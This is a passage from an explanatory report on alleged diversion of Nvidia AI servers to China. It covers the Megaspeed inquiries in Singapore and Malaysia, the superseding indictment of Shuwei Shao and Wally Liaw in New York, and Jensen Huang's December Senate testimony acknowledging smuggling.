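Neither Singapore nor Malaysia appears to have responded publicly to the Lui indictment. Singapore's ministry did not mention Lui or Earthmade in its November statement, although prosecutors name the country as part of the alleged route. The Associated Press report of Malaysia's October seizure, published less than four weeks after Lui's arrest, does not mention the case either.

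The Malaysian official who allegedly received the March 2024 email also remains unidentified. If the official worked in customs or trade, Malaysia may have known for two and a half years that restricted servers had passed through to China. It may also have had no reason to act, because its permit rule did not yet exist. Malaysia could help settle this by saying what the official asked and what happened to the answer, but coverage of its inquiries has not mentioned any such statement.

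### Megaspeed

No source appears to connect Lui or Earthmade with Megaspeed, the Singapore-based cloud company at the center of the autumn's controversy. But Megaspeed and the New York case together account for most of the chips on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, so what investigators find about Megaspeed could change estimates of the whole chip-smuggling trade.

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after reports of an affair with Alice Huang, and the board reinstated him less than two weeks later. Alice Huang led Megaspeed until 2025. US officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence, an allegation China denies.

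American authorities say they have been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S'pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Singapore opened its own inquiry in February 2025 and says it learned of the American interest only on June 24 that year, when BIS made a voluntary check at the company on what had happened to exported goods. Singapore police interviewed Alice Huang the same day and took her passport.

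Police in Singapore investigated whether servers exported to Malaysia had gone on to another destination, contrary to declarations made in Singapore. In February 2026 they concluded there was insufficient evidence that she had committed an offense over those declarations, but found that she had knowingly given police inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. She received a stern warning and a ban on returning, and left the country on February 26.

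Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said in November that the police were still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom had been in Singapore since the inquiry began. Malaysia's trade ministry said it had not "cleared" Megaspeed or its local subsidiary, Speedmatrix. Malaysiakini's *Miti* (2026) reported that the ministry was working with customs to find out whether any chips the companies had imported were lawfully re-exported.

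Megaspeed says it runs a lawful business. It announced an inventory audit to account for its restricted GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware. An audit could be useful because the suspicion rests partly on a gap between the chips Megaspeed imported and those reportedly in its data centers. But after the dummy servers in the New York case, outsiders would have good reason to discount an audit that only counted boxes and serial numbers.

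### The new defendant in New York

The superseding indictment of December 8 linked the US case against Supermicro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, to the questions about Megaspeed. It added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a 52-year-old Chinese citizen who owns several companies. One of them develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

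Prosecutors allege that Shao financed purchases of Nvidia-equipped servers, coordinated their shipment to China, and used his companies to hide that the orders were for Megaspeed and Chinese customers. Some of those customers allegedly had ties to the Chinese military. Broadband Breakfast's *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report, calls this the administration's "most definitive allegation to date" that Megaspeed facilitated smuggling. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed. The indictment does not name Alice Huang or accuse her of wrongdoing, but it refers to an "Owner-1" whom a source identified to Reuters as her.

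The fullest account of the messages comes from Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). Inquisitr produces its stories with AI tools, so the details deserve some caution, but it lists the Justice Department and the Associated Press among its sources. The alleged sequence in 2025 runs as follows:

| Date in 2025 | Alleged or reported event |
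|---|---|
| Late February | Supermicro places a compliance hold on Megaspeed |
| After the hold | Liaw asks the broker Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun to order more than 1,000 servers for Shao through a Japanese company, and texts that the real buyer is Megaspeed |
| April 1 | Liaw thanks Shao for "bringing big business" |
| June | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its no-sell list, and BIS visits the company |
| July | Liaw asks Shao to order 256 servers quickly |

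If the messages are genuine and complete, they are much more damaging than the texts in the original March indictment. It is hard to think of an innocent reason to buy servers through a third company for a customer that the seller's compliance staff have blocked, especially when Sun had allegedly told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass the checks. The defense could still argue that evading a company's internal hold is different from exporting to China. Liaw has pleaded not guilty.

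The Japanese company also points to a weakness in the November 2026 licensing rule, which does not cover Japan.

It is less clear whether prosecutors now allege that a larger amount was diverted. The Straits Times, using a Reuters report, says the new indictment alleges a scheme to divert more than $2.5 billion in servers. In March, prosecutors gave that figure for everything the Southeast Asian buyer bought, and a much smaller minimum for what went to China. The larger figure may be what the alleged conspirators aimed to divert rather than the value of servers that investigators have traced.

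Shao and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, the former Supermicro manager, are both fugitives, so Liaw may be the only one of the three to face a jury. Each is charged with conspiring to violate the export law, to smuggle and to defraud the United States. Lui is also charged with conspiring to violate the export law, but the official announcements of the two cases otherwise have little in common except the FBI's Roman Rozhavsky, who took part in both. His division handles counterintelligence across the country, so his involvement isn't evidence that the cases are linked.

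### What Nvidia used to say, and what Huang said in December

Nvidia long played down the problem. In May 2025 Jensen Huang told reporters in Taipei that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion, and pointed out that one of the company's newest systems weighed nearly two tons. Two months later, Nvidia responded to the Financial Times report of $1 billion in smuggled chips by arguing that building data centers from smuggled products made no technical or economic sense, because the company serviced and supported only authorized products.

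The remark about weight did not apply to much lighter machines, such as those in Earthmade's alleged January 2024 order. "No evidence" was also a strong claim in May 2025. Three months earlier, Singapore had charged three people with deceiving server suppliers, although nobody had yet established where the servers went.

Huang took a different position before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, two days after House lawmakers had questioned him behind closed doors for more than 11 hours. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled," he told the committee's chair, Tim Scott (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes his testimony as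 the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were smuggled to China.

Huang's admission that smuggling happens came late, 14 months after Alan Hao Hsu pleaded guilty in Texas. In March 2026 Nvidia was already citing the blocked Georgia orders as proof that its checks worked, which assumed that people were trying to smuggle its products. Huang did not admit that Nvidia had sold chips to a smuggler. On Megaspeed, he told lawmakers that Nvidia had not developed evidence of diversion and promised to "get to the bottom" of it.

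Five days later, prosecutors unsealed the indictment of Shao. Much of their evidence consists of private messages that Nvidia would not have seen, so the indictment does not show that Huang misled the committee. But Nvidia evidently had some concerns about Megaspeed, because it had stopped selling to the company about a year and a half before the hearing. Senators could reasonably ask what Nvidia had learned in the meantime. Attorney General Todd Blanche said in early December that the Justice Department had no evidence that Huang had broken the law.

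*Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records that Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, used her opening statement to accuse Huang of spending years boosting profits at the expense of national security. She also asked why the government had let him.

Nvidia has since told the Securities and Exchange Commission that it would delay its quarterly report while it examined possible export control violations and reviewed what it had told investors. The company says it is cooperating with the government.
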